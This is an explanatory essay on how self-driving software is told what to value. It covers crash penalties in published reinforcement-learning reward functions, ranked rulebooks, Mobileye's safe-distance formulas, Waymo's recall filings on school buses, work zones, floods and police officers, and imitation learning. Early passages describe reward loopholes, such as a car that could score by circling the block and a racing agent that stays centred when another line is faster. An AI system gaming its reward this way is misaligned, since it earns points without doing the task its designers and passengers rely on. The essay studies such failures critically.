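Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. Thirteen clearly scored the car on its driving habits, and two more arguably did. The designers gave points for overtaking or keeping away from other vehicles, and took points away for changing lanes, straying from the centre of the lane or not steering straight. One reward function penalised the car for having its turn signal on. Each habit is usually sensible, but a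 penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian, which is when a lane change matters most.

A badly chosen reward can also contain a loophole, a way to score well without doing the job. If a car earns one point for every kilometre it drives, it can keep circling the block without ever delivering its passenger. Knox and colleagues found no loophole this blatant in the driving papers, and suspected that trial and error had already removed them. They found a milder one in a racing game, where the software was rewarded for keeping to the centre of the track and stayed there even when another line was faster.

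Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged. The best-known method rewards the car for getting closer to its destination and subtracts the same amount when it moves away, so a lap of the block adds no net reward. Knox and colleagues accept shaping if designers keep it separate from the true reward and can show that it does no harm. Of the thirteen papers that used shaping, they examined eight closely, and none of those eight met either condition.

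Attributes the designer forgets do as much damage as badly chosen ones. If the reward function has no term for an outcome, training does not teach the car to seek or avoid it. Ordinary training may never reveal the omission, because the missing attribute may matter only in unusual situations.

### What a crash has to cost

The most revealing test in the 2021 paper concerns risk. It compares three drives: one that reaches its destination, one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Any sensible reward function should rank the completed drive first and the crash last. The designer can then ask how often the car would have to crash before driving scored no better than staying parked. If p is the share of drives that succeed, the two are equal when:

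G(parked) = p × G(completed) + (1 − p) × G(crashed)

If a reward function gives 1 point per kilometre and subtracts C points for a crash, a completed 10 km trip scores 10, a parked car scores 0 and a drive that crashes halfway scores 5 − C. Driving and staying parked score equally when there are (C − 5) ÷ 10 completed trips for every crash. Those trips cover C − 5 kilometres and the crashed drive adds another 5, so the break-even rate is one crash per C kilometres. Even a penalty of 100 points therefore makes driving score higher than staying parked for any car that crashes less than once every 100 km.

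Knox and colleagues could apply the test to nine published reward functions. Seven failed because they scored a drive that ended in a crash above a parked car. One of these came from Dosovitskiy and colleagues' 2017 paper on CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gave one point for each metre of progress and, by Knox and colleagues' reading, subtracted only 0.00002 points for total damage to the car. Another, which Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka used for a roundabout in 2019, subtracted 1 point for each second and 10 for a collision, so a car stuck behind an obstacle for much more than ten seconds would have scored better by hitting it.

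The two reward functions that passed were not very strict. Under Isele and colleagues' 2018 function for crossing junctions, one crash for every five successful crossings would be acceptable. Cai and colleagues' 2019 function for driving through crowds was the strictest of the nine.

| Reward function | Parked | Crash halfway | Completed | Driving and parking score equally at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
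| Dosovitskiy and colleagues | 0 | 501 | 1,003 | no crash rate, since crashing beats parking |
| Chen and colleagues | −50 | 602 | 1,225 | no crash rate, since crashing beats parking |
| Isele and colleagues | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 | one crash per 0.11 km |
| Cai and colleagues | −120 | −2,342 | −31 | one crash per 1.02 km |

(Knox and colleagues print −516 for the crash in the last row. That omits the part of the penalty that depends on speed, but their break-even distance includes it.)

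None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that of a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even under Cai and colleagues' function, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as Knox's team estimated for such a teenager and still count as acceptable. The functions came from research projects, one of them a racing game, so they don't show how Waymo or Tesla scores driving, and the calculations rest on assumed trip lengths and speeds. Still, the results show that experienced researchers routinely published reward functions without checking what they meant.

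One argument for the small penalties is that the car crashes constantly early in training, so a heavy penalty would teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start with a light penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

### The car that will not leave the junction

Suppose the designer asks for no more than one crash per million kilometres. By the same arithmetic, the penalty has to be a million points. Halfway through its 10 km trip, the car reaches a junction where crossing carries a 1-in-100,000 risk of a crash. Crossing therefore loses the car 10 points on average, while finishing the trip would earn it only 5. It loses no points by standing still, so it waits forever unless the risk falls.

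In one sense the reward is working, because this junction alone would use up the crash allowance for a 10 km trip. A car parked at the kerb could reasonably stay there. The car at the junction has a queue behind it, but the reward function scores both cars the same because it has no term for blocking traffic.

The obvious fix is to penalize the car for blocking the road. At 1 point per minute, the car will accept an extra one-in-a-million crash risk to save a minute. If it expects a safe gap in two minutes, it waits, because the 2-point penalty for waiting is less than the expected 10-point penalty for going now. That may be right if the driver behind is impatient, but not if the vehicle behind is an ambulance. At 10 points per minute, the penalty for the same wait is 20 points, so the car goes, and it takes the same risk for an impatient driver as for an ambulance.

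The higher penalty also causes problems at a flooded road, where a car that has correctly stopped at the edge loses 600 points in an hour. If the reward function treats being swept away as a crash, the car will drive in to avoid that loss whenever it estimates the chance of being swept away at less than 0.06 per cent. The designer can add exceptions for ambulances and floods, but each one needs its own point value, and the software has to recognise when it applies.

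Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in dollars, which at least gives the numbers a common unit. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a one-in-a-million risk of death would cost $11.60. A designer could compare that with what people would pay to clear a blocked street. The comparison makes the trade-off explicit, but the pedestrian who bears the risk may not be among the people who save time, and adding up dollars does not settle whether that is fair.

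Large penalties also make learning slow. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) shows that if p is the probability of a crash on a drive and r is the penalty, the variance of the score is roughly p × r². With a 1-in-100,000 chance of a crash per trip and a million-point penalty, the variance is 10 million, so the standard deviation is about 3,200 points for trips that normally earn 10. To estimate a policy's average score to within about a point, engineers would need around 10 million trips, or 100 million kilometres, and would have to repeat them after each substantial change. Simulated trips can replace real ones only if the simulator's rare crashes resemble real crashes.

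The 2016 paper therefore takes crash avoidance out of the reward. A learned part chooses the car's goals, such as its target speed and which vehicles to give way to. A part that does not learn then finds a path that fits those goals without breaking fixed safety limits. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019) compares a similar restriction with ordinary penalties in simulation. The ordinary learner earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost between 1 and 5 for a collision, so even with the largest penalty, about five successes offset one crash. The restricted learner could choose only actions that the researchers' model classified as acceptable, and it never incurred the collision penalty.

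### What changed after 2021

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found some progress. Several designers had made the crash penalty depend on speed or on what the car hit, so that brushing a post no longer carried the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian. Others penalised near misses, for example when the time left before a collision fell below a threshold. But most of the papers still added the terms together, often without weights, and designers who used weights usually tuned them by hand. Nine papers left out comfort entirely, and none adapted its reward to the driving context. The review covers at least five of the nine functions that Knox and colleagues had tested, so its sample is only partly new.

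The two reviews also disagree about penalizing risky driving. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a crash penalty with a continuous penalty for risky behavior, such as following too closely. By Knox and colleagues' standard, much of that is shaping, because it penalizes a driving habit rather than an outcome such as a crash. One argument for the newer advice is that a near miss frightens people even when nobody is hurt, so it is partly an outcome too. The continuous penalty also gives the learner feedback long before the first crash. However, a large penalty for small gaps could keep the car from ever merging into heavy traffic.

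Newer reward functions set the safety penalty in different ways. *AD4RL* (2024), a set of benchmarks for driving software, deducts 1 point for an accident, multiplied by a weight that is typically the largest of five. *ROSARL* (2023) calculates the penalty from the structure of the environment and proves that the resulting behaviour minimises the chance of reaching an unsafe state. That suits a robot that must never enter certain areas, but a taxi takes some risk whenever it moves, so its reward function must also specify how much risk a journey is worth.

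*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) combines a large fixed crash penalty with a shaping term, and reports that the car learned to drive safely even with the penalty set to zero, as long as it received no reward after a collision. This is evidence that a car can learn caution from a good shaping term. But without the penalty, a crashed drive keeps all the reward it accumulated before the crash, so whether it outscores a parked car depends entirely on how much reward the shaping term gives for standing still. Engineers can also estimate rewards from recorded human driving, though they still need a way to check the result.

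### Ranking rules instead of weighing them

The main alternative to measuring everything on a single scale is to rank rules by importance. A lower rule counts only when the options tie on every higher one. Mathematicians call this lexicographic ordering because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then the next. If avoiding crashes comes first, no amount of saved time can justify a crash, so engineers don't have to decide how many minutes a crash is worth.

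*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes a more flexible version used on self-driving cars at nuTonomy, a company owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv. Each rule in a rulebook measures how badly an outcome breaks it, with zero for full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above the limit, so a car that has to speed does so briefly. The ranking can also be incomplete. One rule may outrank another, the two may rank equally, or the rulebook may leave them unranked (*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, 2021). Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that y breaks more badly than x does.

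Suppose a lorry has stopped in the car's lane, and a solid line separates the lane from oncoming traffic. The car can wait, squeeze past inside its lane, or cross the line and pass with room to spare. If "do not stay blocked" outranks both "keep clear of obstacles" and "stay in lane", the car will pass the lorry. It will cross the line if clearance outranks lane keeping, and squeeze past if lane keeping outranks clearance. Censi and colleagues produced both behaviours in a similar scene by swapping the order of those two rules in nuTonomy's planner. Anyone can read such a ranking and object to it, but few people could do the same with a list of weights.

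A strict ranking surely has to put the rule against crashes first. Driving in the oncoming lane always carries some risk, even if it is only one in a billion. If the rule counts expected crashes, that risk outweighs any delay, and the car stays behind the lorry forever. Engineers can treat risks below some threshold as zero, but then somebody has to choose the threshold, which, like the weights, determines how much danger the car accepts in order to get moving.

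Rulebooks can require hand-tuned thresholds. Abouelazm and colleagues criticise a lexicographic learning system for needing such thresholds and recommend rulebooks to avoid them, but the clearance rule in nuTonomy's example includes one for the minimum distance from an obstacle. Rulebooks also need weights when two rules have equal rank. When Censi and colleagues added together a rule against changing lanes close to a junction and a rule against turning away from the lane's direction, the car's path depended on the weight they chose.

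Ranking the rules makes a car's choices visible, but it can also lead to choices that many people would reject. In one of nuTonomy's experiments, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and the car could not stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions equally, the car swerved into the other lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit at a lower speed. When the rulebook treated collisions that were the car's fault as worse than those someone else caused, the car stayed in its lane and hit at a higher speed.

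### An officer waving traffic through a red light

A ranking of rules seems to suit this case well. "Do not hit anyone" comes first, then "follow the directions of a police officer", then "obey the signal". When the officer waves the car forward, it goes unless someone is in the way, because waiting would break a higher rule than ignoring the signal. A weighted sum can produce the same result, but only if the weights are right for every combination of officer, signal and traffic.

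The ranking works less well when the car is unsure what the officer means. Suppose the software estimates a 51 per cent chance that the officer is waving this car through and a 49 per cent chance that the officer is holding it back while waving someone else on. Going has a 49 per cent chance of disobeying the officer, and waiting has a 51 per cent chance. Under a strict ranking by expected violations, the car goes, and the red light has no effect because lower-ranked rules only break exact ties. Most human drivers would treat the red light as a reason to wait for a clearer gesture.

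A rulebook ranks outcomes, but the car must choose between actions without knowing their outcomes. Engineers could add a rule requiring, say, 90 per cent confidence that an officer is waving the car through before it passes a red light. A higher threshold will make the car ignore real officers more often, and a lower one will make it run more red lights because it mistook a pedestrian's wave to a friend for an officer's signal.

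### Safety as a matter of distance

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, tried to handle part of the problem with formal rules instead of a ranking. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) defines Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which turns five common-sense principles into mathematics: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on your right of way, take care where you cannot see, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. RSS aims only to keep the car from causing a crash, since no car can guarantee that nobody will hit it.

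For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is:

gap = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² ÷ 2b − v_f² ÷ 2B

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes at B while the rear car accelerates at a until it responds and then brakes at only b. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ at half a second, a at 2 metres per second squared, b at 4 and B at 8, the gap is about 40 metres. A car closer than this has to brake after its response time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always does so will never hit the one in front, provided that the front car keeps within the assumed limits and does not reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a machine-checked proof of this kind, but it covers only motion along the lane.

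The formula needs no crash penalty, but the designer must still choose values for its assumptions. If the front car brakes harder than B, the guarantee fails. If the designer allows for a front car that stops instantly, the gap in the example grows to 65 metres, and in city traffic other drivers would keep pulling into it. Mobileye's *Vision Zero* (2019) lists agile driving among the model's goals because an overly defensive car would block traffic. The 2017 paper argues that regulators should set the values.

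At the stopped lorry, RSS specifies how far away an oncoming vehicle must be, but not whether the car may cross a solid line. If an oncoming vehicle comes too close during the manoeuvre, the basic response is for both to brake, which could leave the car stopped beside the lorry and the road blocked in both directions. RSS helps even less with the officer, because it can stop the car from hitting cross traffic but does not determine whether the officer or the signal has authority. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) translates parts of RSS into a logic of obligations and permissions, which makes it possible to derive what the rules imply, but it does not cover general traffic law.

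### The defenders' case and what it leaves open

Supporters of ranked rules and formal distances don't claim that either can run a car alone. A sensible design would use distance limits to rule out dangerous paths, a ranking to settle conflicts between laws, and weights or learning to make the ride comfortable. The numbers that matter most would then be few and open to inspection. Censi and colleagues want public debate and national regulation, rather than engineers, to set the priorities that concern safety and liability, with each company free to decide the rest. This is a strong answer to the complaint that somebody still has to choose, since people already argue in public about speed limits and rights of way.

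It is harder to make the rules complete. In 2019, nuTonomy's cars ran on about 15 rules within a limited operating domain. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups, down to "do not scare farm animals". A large engineering team could manage 200 rules, but the ranking also has to hold up in combinations that nobody anticipated. Some of the faults in Waymo's recall filings look like priority errors.

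The rules also rely on words such as "blocked", "obstacle" and "officer", which the software has to apply to what its sensors detect. A lorry waiting at a red light and a lorry unloading furniture can look identical for the first minute, but only the second is an obstacle to drive round. The Waymos that queued behind a broken-down car at Lake and Arguello on 4 July may have had a good rule for passing obstacles, but it would not have helped if the software classified the car as ordinary traffic.

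Engineers still lack a reliable way to check a finished reward function, whether it uses weights or ranks. Abouelazm and colleagues found only one general method, the manual checks of Knox and colleagues, and they consider it impractical for something as complex as driving. They suggest starting with software that automatically generates dangerous scenarios and looks for crashes. Such a search could expose a reward that makes the car reckless, but it would miss one that leaves the car waiting behind a lorry that will never move, because waiting doesn't cause a crash.

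## What Waymo's recall filings say went wrong

Outsiders can read what Waymo tells its regulator, NHTSA, after its software fails, but they cannot inspect the software's priorities, whether engineers wrote them as rules or training produced them. A recall is a formal report to NHTSA that a vehicle has a safety defect. It seldom takes a Waymo off the road, because the company owns every car in its fleet and can repair them all with a software update or a new limit on where they drive. Waymo filed five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026.

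| Recall | Filed | Cars | What the cars did | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084 | 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove past school buses that were showing their stop signals | None |
| 26E026 | 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for a flooded road but did not stop | None reported, but a flood swept away one empty car |
| 26E035 | 17 June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway work zones at speed | None reported |
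| 26E086 | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | None |
| 26E087 | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off after an officer had signalled them to stop | One |

In its December, May and June filings, Waymo estimated that 100 per cent of the listed cars had the defect, because they all ran the affected software. When an ordinary carmaker recalls a model for a faulty part, often only a small share of the cars have the fault.

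### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. From September 2025, some Waymos slowed or stopped for such a bus, then drove on while its signals were still active. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the NHTSA form on which manufacturers describe a defect. Its software includes features that keep the car from holding up "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. While a car was waiting, the software sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and moved it out of the way.

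These features predated the fault, which began with a software release of 20 August 2025. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the software predicted what other road users meant to do. The software then began to misclassify encounters with school buses as cases of blocking a priority vehicle. The new predictions may well have been better on average, but they caused errors in combination with an unchanged feature. Engineers rerun old tests on each new release to look for this kind of fault.

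Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then kept going. That month an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving round a school bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. Also in October, Waymo's engineers examined a rise in such incidents and traced the behaviour to the priority-vehicle features. On 30 October, an internal safety committee decided to release a fix before the next scheduled update, and every affected car had it by 17 November. The new software no longer prioritises clearing the way for other vehicles over staying stopped for a school bus.

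Waymo decided to file the recall on 2 December, after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, among other things. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault, dated between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. (A Waymo did strike a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA is investigating that separately.)

Violations continued after the repair. Austin's school district documented 19, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. According to The Robot Report, the district complained that five incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of those cars may still have had the old version, because the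 update took until 17 November to reach the whole fleet, but that cannot explain later violations. By the time Koopman wrote about the dispute, the Austin count had reached 24, and the most recent violation he knew of anywhere was on 12 January 2026.

In its letter, which Government Technology quotes, the district told Waymo that its updates were "clearly not working as intended". It asked the company to keep its cars off the road while buses were loading and unloading. Waymo declined, citing its low rate of injury crashes with pedestrians and saying that its performance around school buses had improved materially since the update. It also worked with the district to record school buses' light patterns in various conditions, giving its engineers more data for training and testing. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman argued that a good general record does not excuse a known fault. Districts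 publish the times and places of their bus stops, and Austin has an app that tracks its buses, so he thought Waymo could have found a way to avoid the buses until it had a proven fix.

Koopman also argued that Waymo was doing much worse than Austin's human drivers. Waymo had 24 violations among about 200 cars, or 12 per hundred, while he estimated roughly 1 per hundred human drivers. However, robotaxis meet more school buses than private cars do because they spend far more of the day on the road, so a fair comparison would count violations per encounter.

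He also cited a police statistic that about 98 per cent of drivers ticketed in the autumn term did not get a second ticket, and took it to mean that people learn from the fine. This is weak evidence, because if only about 1 per cent of drivers get a ticket in a term, nearly all ticketed drivers would avoid a second one even if they had learned nothing from the first.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a repair worked, covering 2,895 cars. Waymo said it had repaired the whole fleet by 17 November 2025, but most of the reported incidents happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The NTSB is also investigating a violation from January 2026, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026).

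Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. This is the best public evidence that its later changes worked, because the fleet grew during those months. But schools were closed for the summer for part of that time, and a car gets a citation only if a camera or a person records the violation. If the last citation was in March, violations continued for about four months after the repair.

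### Freeway work zones

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a planned work zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognized and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

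A passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS San Francisco about a ride through a work zone that month. Lanes were merging around the car, and there were construction signs and lights in view and police in the distance, but "it sped up", he said (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

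In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the defect to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards and/or failing to recognize" the work zone. It gave this explanation for the seven cars in the Bay Area, but for the six in Phoenix it mentioned only a failure to recognise the closure signs.

The two faults can be hard to separate, so the phrase is less evasive than it sounds. In the textbook planner, the expected penalty for entering a lane includes the probability that the lane is closed multiplied by the penalty for driving in a closed lane. Suppose staying in the open lane, among merging traffic, has an expected penalty of 40 points and the closed-lane penalty is 100. If the software puts the probability of a closure at 90 per cent, the expected penalty for entering is 90 points and the car stays out. At 30 per cent, it is 30 points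 and the car goes in. The car would also go in if the probability were 90 per cent but the closed-lane penalty were only 33 points, or if both were moderately wrong, since 60 per cent of 60 points is 36. An outside observer would see the same swerve between the cones in all three cases. Slade's account fits either explanation, because a car might speed up to get clear of merging traffic or because the software took the work zone for open road.

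Waymo's repair addressed both possibilities. According to the amended form of 2 July, also published by NHTSA, the updated software recognizes work zones better and gives them a higher priority over other hazards. The car also slows down when the software detects that it may be in a work zone. Waymo improved how it identifies planned closures and gave its remote helpers more ways to assist a car that has entered one.

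According to the form, the software update began on 16 June and was completed on 29 June. On 25 June, before the update was complete, Waymo "began to resume freeway operations". That wording does not establish that paying passengers were on board. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* notes that in Phoenix, the company had given employees freeway rides before offering them to customers. Public service may therefore have returned some weeks later. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* says only that it returned "in the summer".

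The form mentions no collision in these incidents, and InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* found no reports of injuries or deaths.

### The freeway fault returns

In September, Waymo extended freeway rides to Austin. Its cars had eight more closed-lane incidents from 1 October to 6 November, and another three on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

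Waymo counted 13 incidents over 38 days in the spring and 11 over 40 days in the autumn. These counts are similar but not strictly comparable, because Waymo has not published its freeway mileage for either period and its fleet was larger in the autumn. The June filing also refers to "other events" beyond the 13, while the autumn count covers closed lanes, which need not be work zones. A single night can also account for much of a total. Seven of the spring incidents happened on 18 May. The June repair may have helped, but it was not enough to prevent further incidents.

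On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the agency called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The DMV cited three cars that had driven into a closure on US 101 near Burlingame, and another that had tried to pass highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. It stressed that both incidents came after an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective action. Before returning to freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations.

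Waymo replied that the US 101 incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It continued freeway testing with people behind the wheel, and suspended freeway rides in its other markets while it evaluated the cars' performance.

On Interstate 280, the police were running a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back while crews clear debris or a crash ahead. The Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder to get past before police blocked it. No cone or sign marks a traffic break, so drivers have to infer the rule from what the patrol car is doing. Hogan was confused by his first one, but he slowed down and stayed behind. Waymo's June repair had improved the car's response to emergency vehicles, but according to the amended form, that improvement applies when the software detects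 a possible work zone, so it may not have applied here.

On 19 November, Waymo filed recall 26E086 over cars entering closed freeway lanes. It covers fifth- and sixth-generation systems, while the June recall covered only the fifth. Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways until it has a permanent repair. In The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the company attributed the incidents to unusual circumstances in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving. Neither that report nor Rivers mentions a competing priority like the one in the June filing, so it is unclear whether the same fault persisted after the earlier repair or the cars encountered a kind of closure it did not cover.

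### Flooded roads and police officers

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. The software detected water that the car might not be able to cross, but the car only slowed down and kept going, and the flood swept it away. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo wrote that the defect may cause its cars to slow but not stop for such water on higher-speed roads. Waymo did not name a competing aim that would explain why the car kept going.

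The same day, Waymo changed its cars' maps and weather rules to keep them away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This was an interim measure, and NHTSA told the company to amend the filing to describe the permanent remedy. In May, Waymo paused service in Texas and Georgia because its cars were still entering flooded streets, according to CBS News.

The other November recall, 26E087, followed a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where officers were directing traffic by hand. The fullest account is *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, from the car-enthusiast site AutoSpies. An officer signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did, but cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times gives the same outline in less detail.

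Waymo began sending out a software update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, almost six months after the crash. AutoSpies attributes the filing delay partly to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle officers directing traffic. By comparison, Waymo restricted its cars within a day of the San Antonio flood and of the Bay Area work-zone incidents.

### Were the car's priorities wrong?

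Jacobs, in *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones*, interpreted the work-zone recall as a problem of prioritisation, and the school bus recall can be read the same way. If that reading is right, both were specification failures, in which the software works as specified but its aims are wrong or in the wrong order. One test is whether the car would still have driven badly if the software had been given every relevant fact about the scene. If so, its priorities were at fault; otherwise, the error was in perception or prediction.

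The school bus case involved both a wrong prediction and a wrong ranking of two duties. A bus with its stop arm out is not going anywhere, as Koopman points out, so a car waiting for it cannot be holding it up. If the software had predicted that the school bus would stay stopped, the car would have had no reason to move for it. But even with perfect predictions, the old software could have driven past the school bus to make way for a public bus stuck behind the Waymo. The ranking was therefore probably already wrong before August 2025, and did no known harm because the software's predictions seldom put the two duties in conflict. Waymo's repair supports this view, because it changed which duty came first.

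The ranking cannot explain every violation. Koopman writes that in many of the videos the car did not visibly stop or even slow down, whereas Waymo's explanation concerns cars that were already yielding. The work with Austin on light patterns also makes more sense if the software sometimes failed to recognise the bus's signals. Waymo's filing is consistent with other causes too. Its engineers were examining "increased rates" of passing school buses, which suggests that some cars had passed them before the August release, and the update included other improvements to driving near school buses. A remote helper's mistake also contributed to one violation. Correcting the ranking could therefore have removed one cause and left the others, which would fit the violations that followed.

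The work-zone filing supports the idea of wrong priorities less than Jacobs suggests. Waymo says the six cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs, so wrong priorities could have contributed to at most seven of the 13 incidents. Waymo did not say how many of those seven involved wrong priorities.

Waymo left the form's "cause" field blank in the flood filing, as it did in the school bus and work-zone filings. The software had detected the danger, but it may have underestimated the water's depth, or the penalty for entering deep water may have been too low. The restriction to higher-speed roads suggests a third possibility, that the software also treated stopping in fast traffic as dangerous and its priorities conflicted. The filing doesn't confirm this.

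The published accounts of the crash at the officer's junction fit two explanations. The car may have had a rule to obey any officer in view, which would let it go as soon as a passing lorry hid the officer. That would be a specification error, because an order to stop stands until the officer cancels it, as a human driver knows. The car might equally have had the right rule but lost track of the officer.

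When Waymo writes that its software "prioritized" something, the word could describe a ranking that engineers wrote by hand, a set of numerical penalties, or behavior that a network learned in training. An older recall offers a rare example of an actual numerical score. In May 2024, a Waymo hit a telephone pole in a Phoenix alley at 8 miles per hour, and Engadget's *Waymo issues recall after one its self-driving taxis crashed into a pole* reports that the software had assigned the pole a low damage score. That is close to a pure specification failure, and engineers could correct it by changing the score.

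Waymo has not published the objective it uses to train its driving networks. If the cars learned to clear the way for buses in training, engineers may have had no single score to change. They would have had to retrain the network with new examples or rewards, or add a fixed rule that overrides it. Koopman speculates that end-to-end training is to blame. That would help explain why the fault persisted after the repair, but so would a hand-written rule that depended on unreliable recognition of the bus's lights.

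## Whether learning from data removes the problem

People can usually demonstrate good driving even if they cannot write down how to do it. A driver who crosses a solid line to avoid a deep puddle has weighed crossing the line against hitting the puddle without scoring either, and a recording captures the result. If engineers collect enough recordings, a network trained on them should learn priorities that no one has put into a formula, including some that the drivers could not explain.

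Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, said the company had once preferred separate modules because they were easier to debug, but found that "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Tesla then scrapped its old code and trained a single network.

Tesla's fleet makes the argument stronger, because it can gather examples of rare situations faster than any team of test drivers could. Elluswamy says the fleet supplies 500 years of driving each day. If that means continuous driving at an average of 30 miles per hour, it comes to about 130 million miles. A situation that arises once in 10 million miles would then turn up about 13 times a day, and one that arises once in a billion miles would turn up about once a week.

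Waymo accepts more of the case for learning from data than its public arguments with Tesla suggest. It replaced many specialised models with a few large ones so that, as it put it in August 2026, data "rather than brittle human priors" would determine what is relevant. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. Waymo and Tesla disagree about whether learning is enough by itself. Waymo built a research model called EMMA that plans a path directly from camera images, much as Tesla's network does. Dolgov said that such a design is easy to start with but "wildly inadequate to go to full autonomy safely and at scale". Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety bar. Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so, because a high bar protects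 its head start, and it has not published the tests behind the claim. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov was more cautious in March 2025, saying "there is no consensus yet" on whether the system should be a single component.

Waymo's separate check on each path also brings back written rules, because it blocks any path that breaks physical limits or traffic laws. If the check enforced traffic laws without exception, it would stop the car from crossing the line to avoid the puddle. If it allows exceptions, somebody has to choose them or train another network to choose them.

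### Copying a driver, and how small errors grow

Tesla's method, training a network to match recorded human driving, is a form of imitation learning. Engineers adjust the network to minimise:

training error = average over recorded moments of (difference between the network's action and the driver's action)

The recordings cover only situations that human drivers got into. Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back from the edge. A small steering error can put the car in a position the recordings hardly cover, where the network is more likely to make another error.

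Suppose a network chooses an action ten times a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong in familiar situations. If the car recovers at once from each mistake, a 30-second stretch of 300 actions contains 0.03 wrong ones on average. If the first mistake instead takes the car into unfamiliar territory, where every later action is also wrong, the average rises to 4.5 in 30 seconds and about 408 in five minutes. The drive is ten times as long but has about 90 times as many wrong actions. Over short stretches, the average is roughly:

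wrong actions ≈ ε × T² ÷ 2

Here ε is the chance of a first mistake at each step and T is the number of steps. Real networks do better than this worst case, because they can usually steer back from a small drift.

The standard remedy is to show the network how to recover from its own mistakes. Tesla is well placed to do this because whenever an owner takes over from FSD (Supervised), the car can record both the error and the human's correction. Waymo's driverless cars provide few such corrections, so Waymo generates improved versions of the driving that its Critic flags and trains on them, as it explained in 2025.

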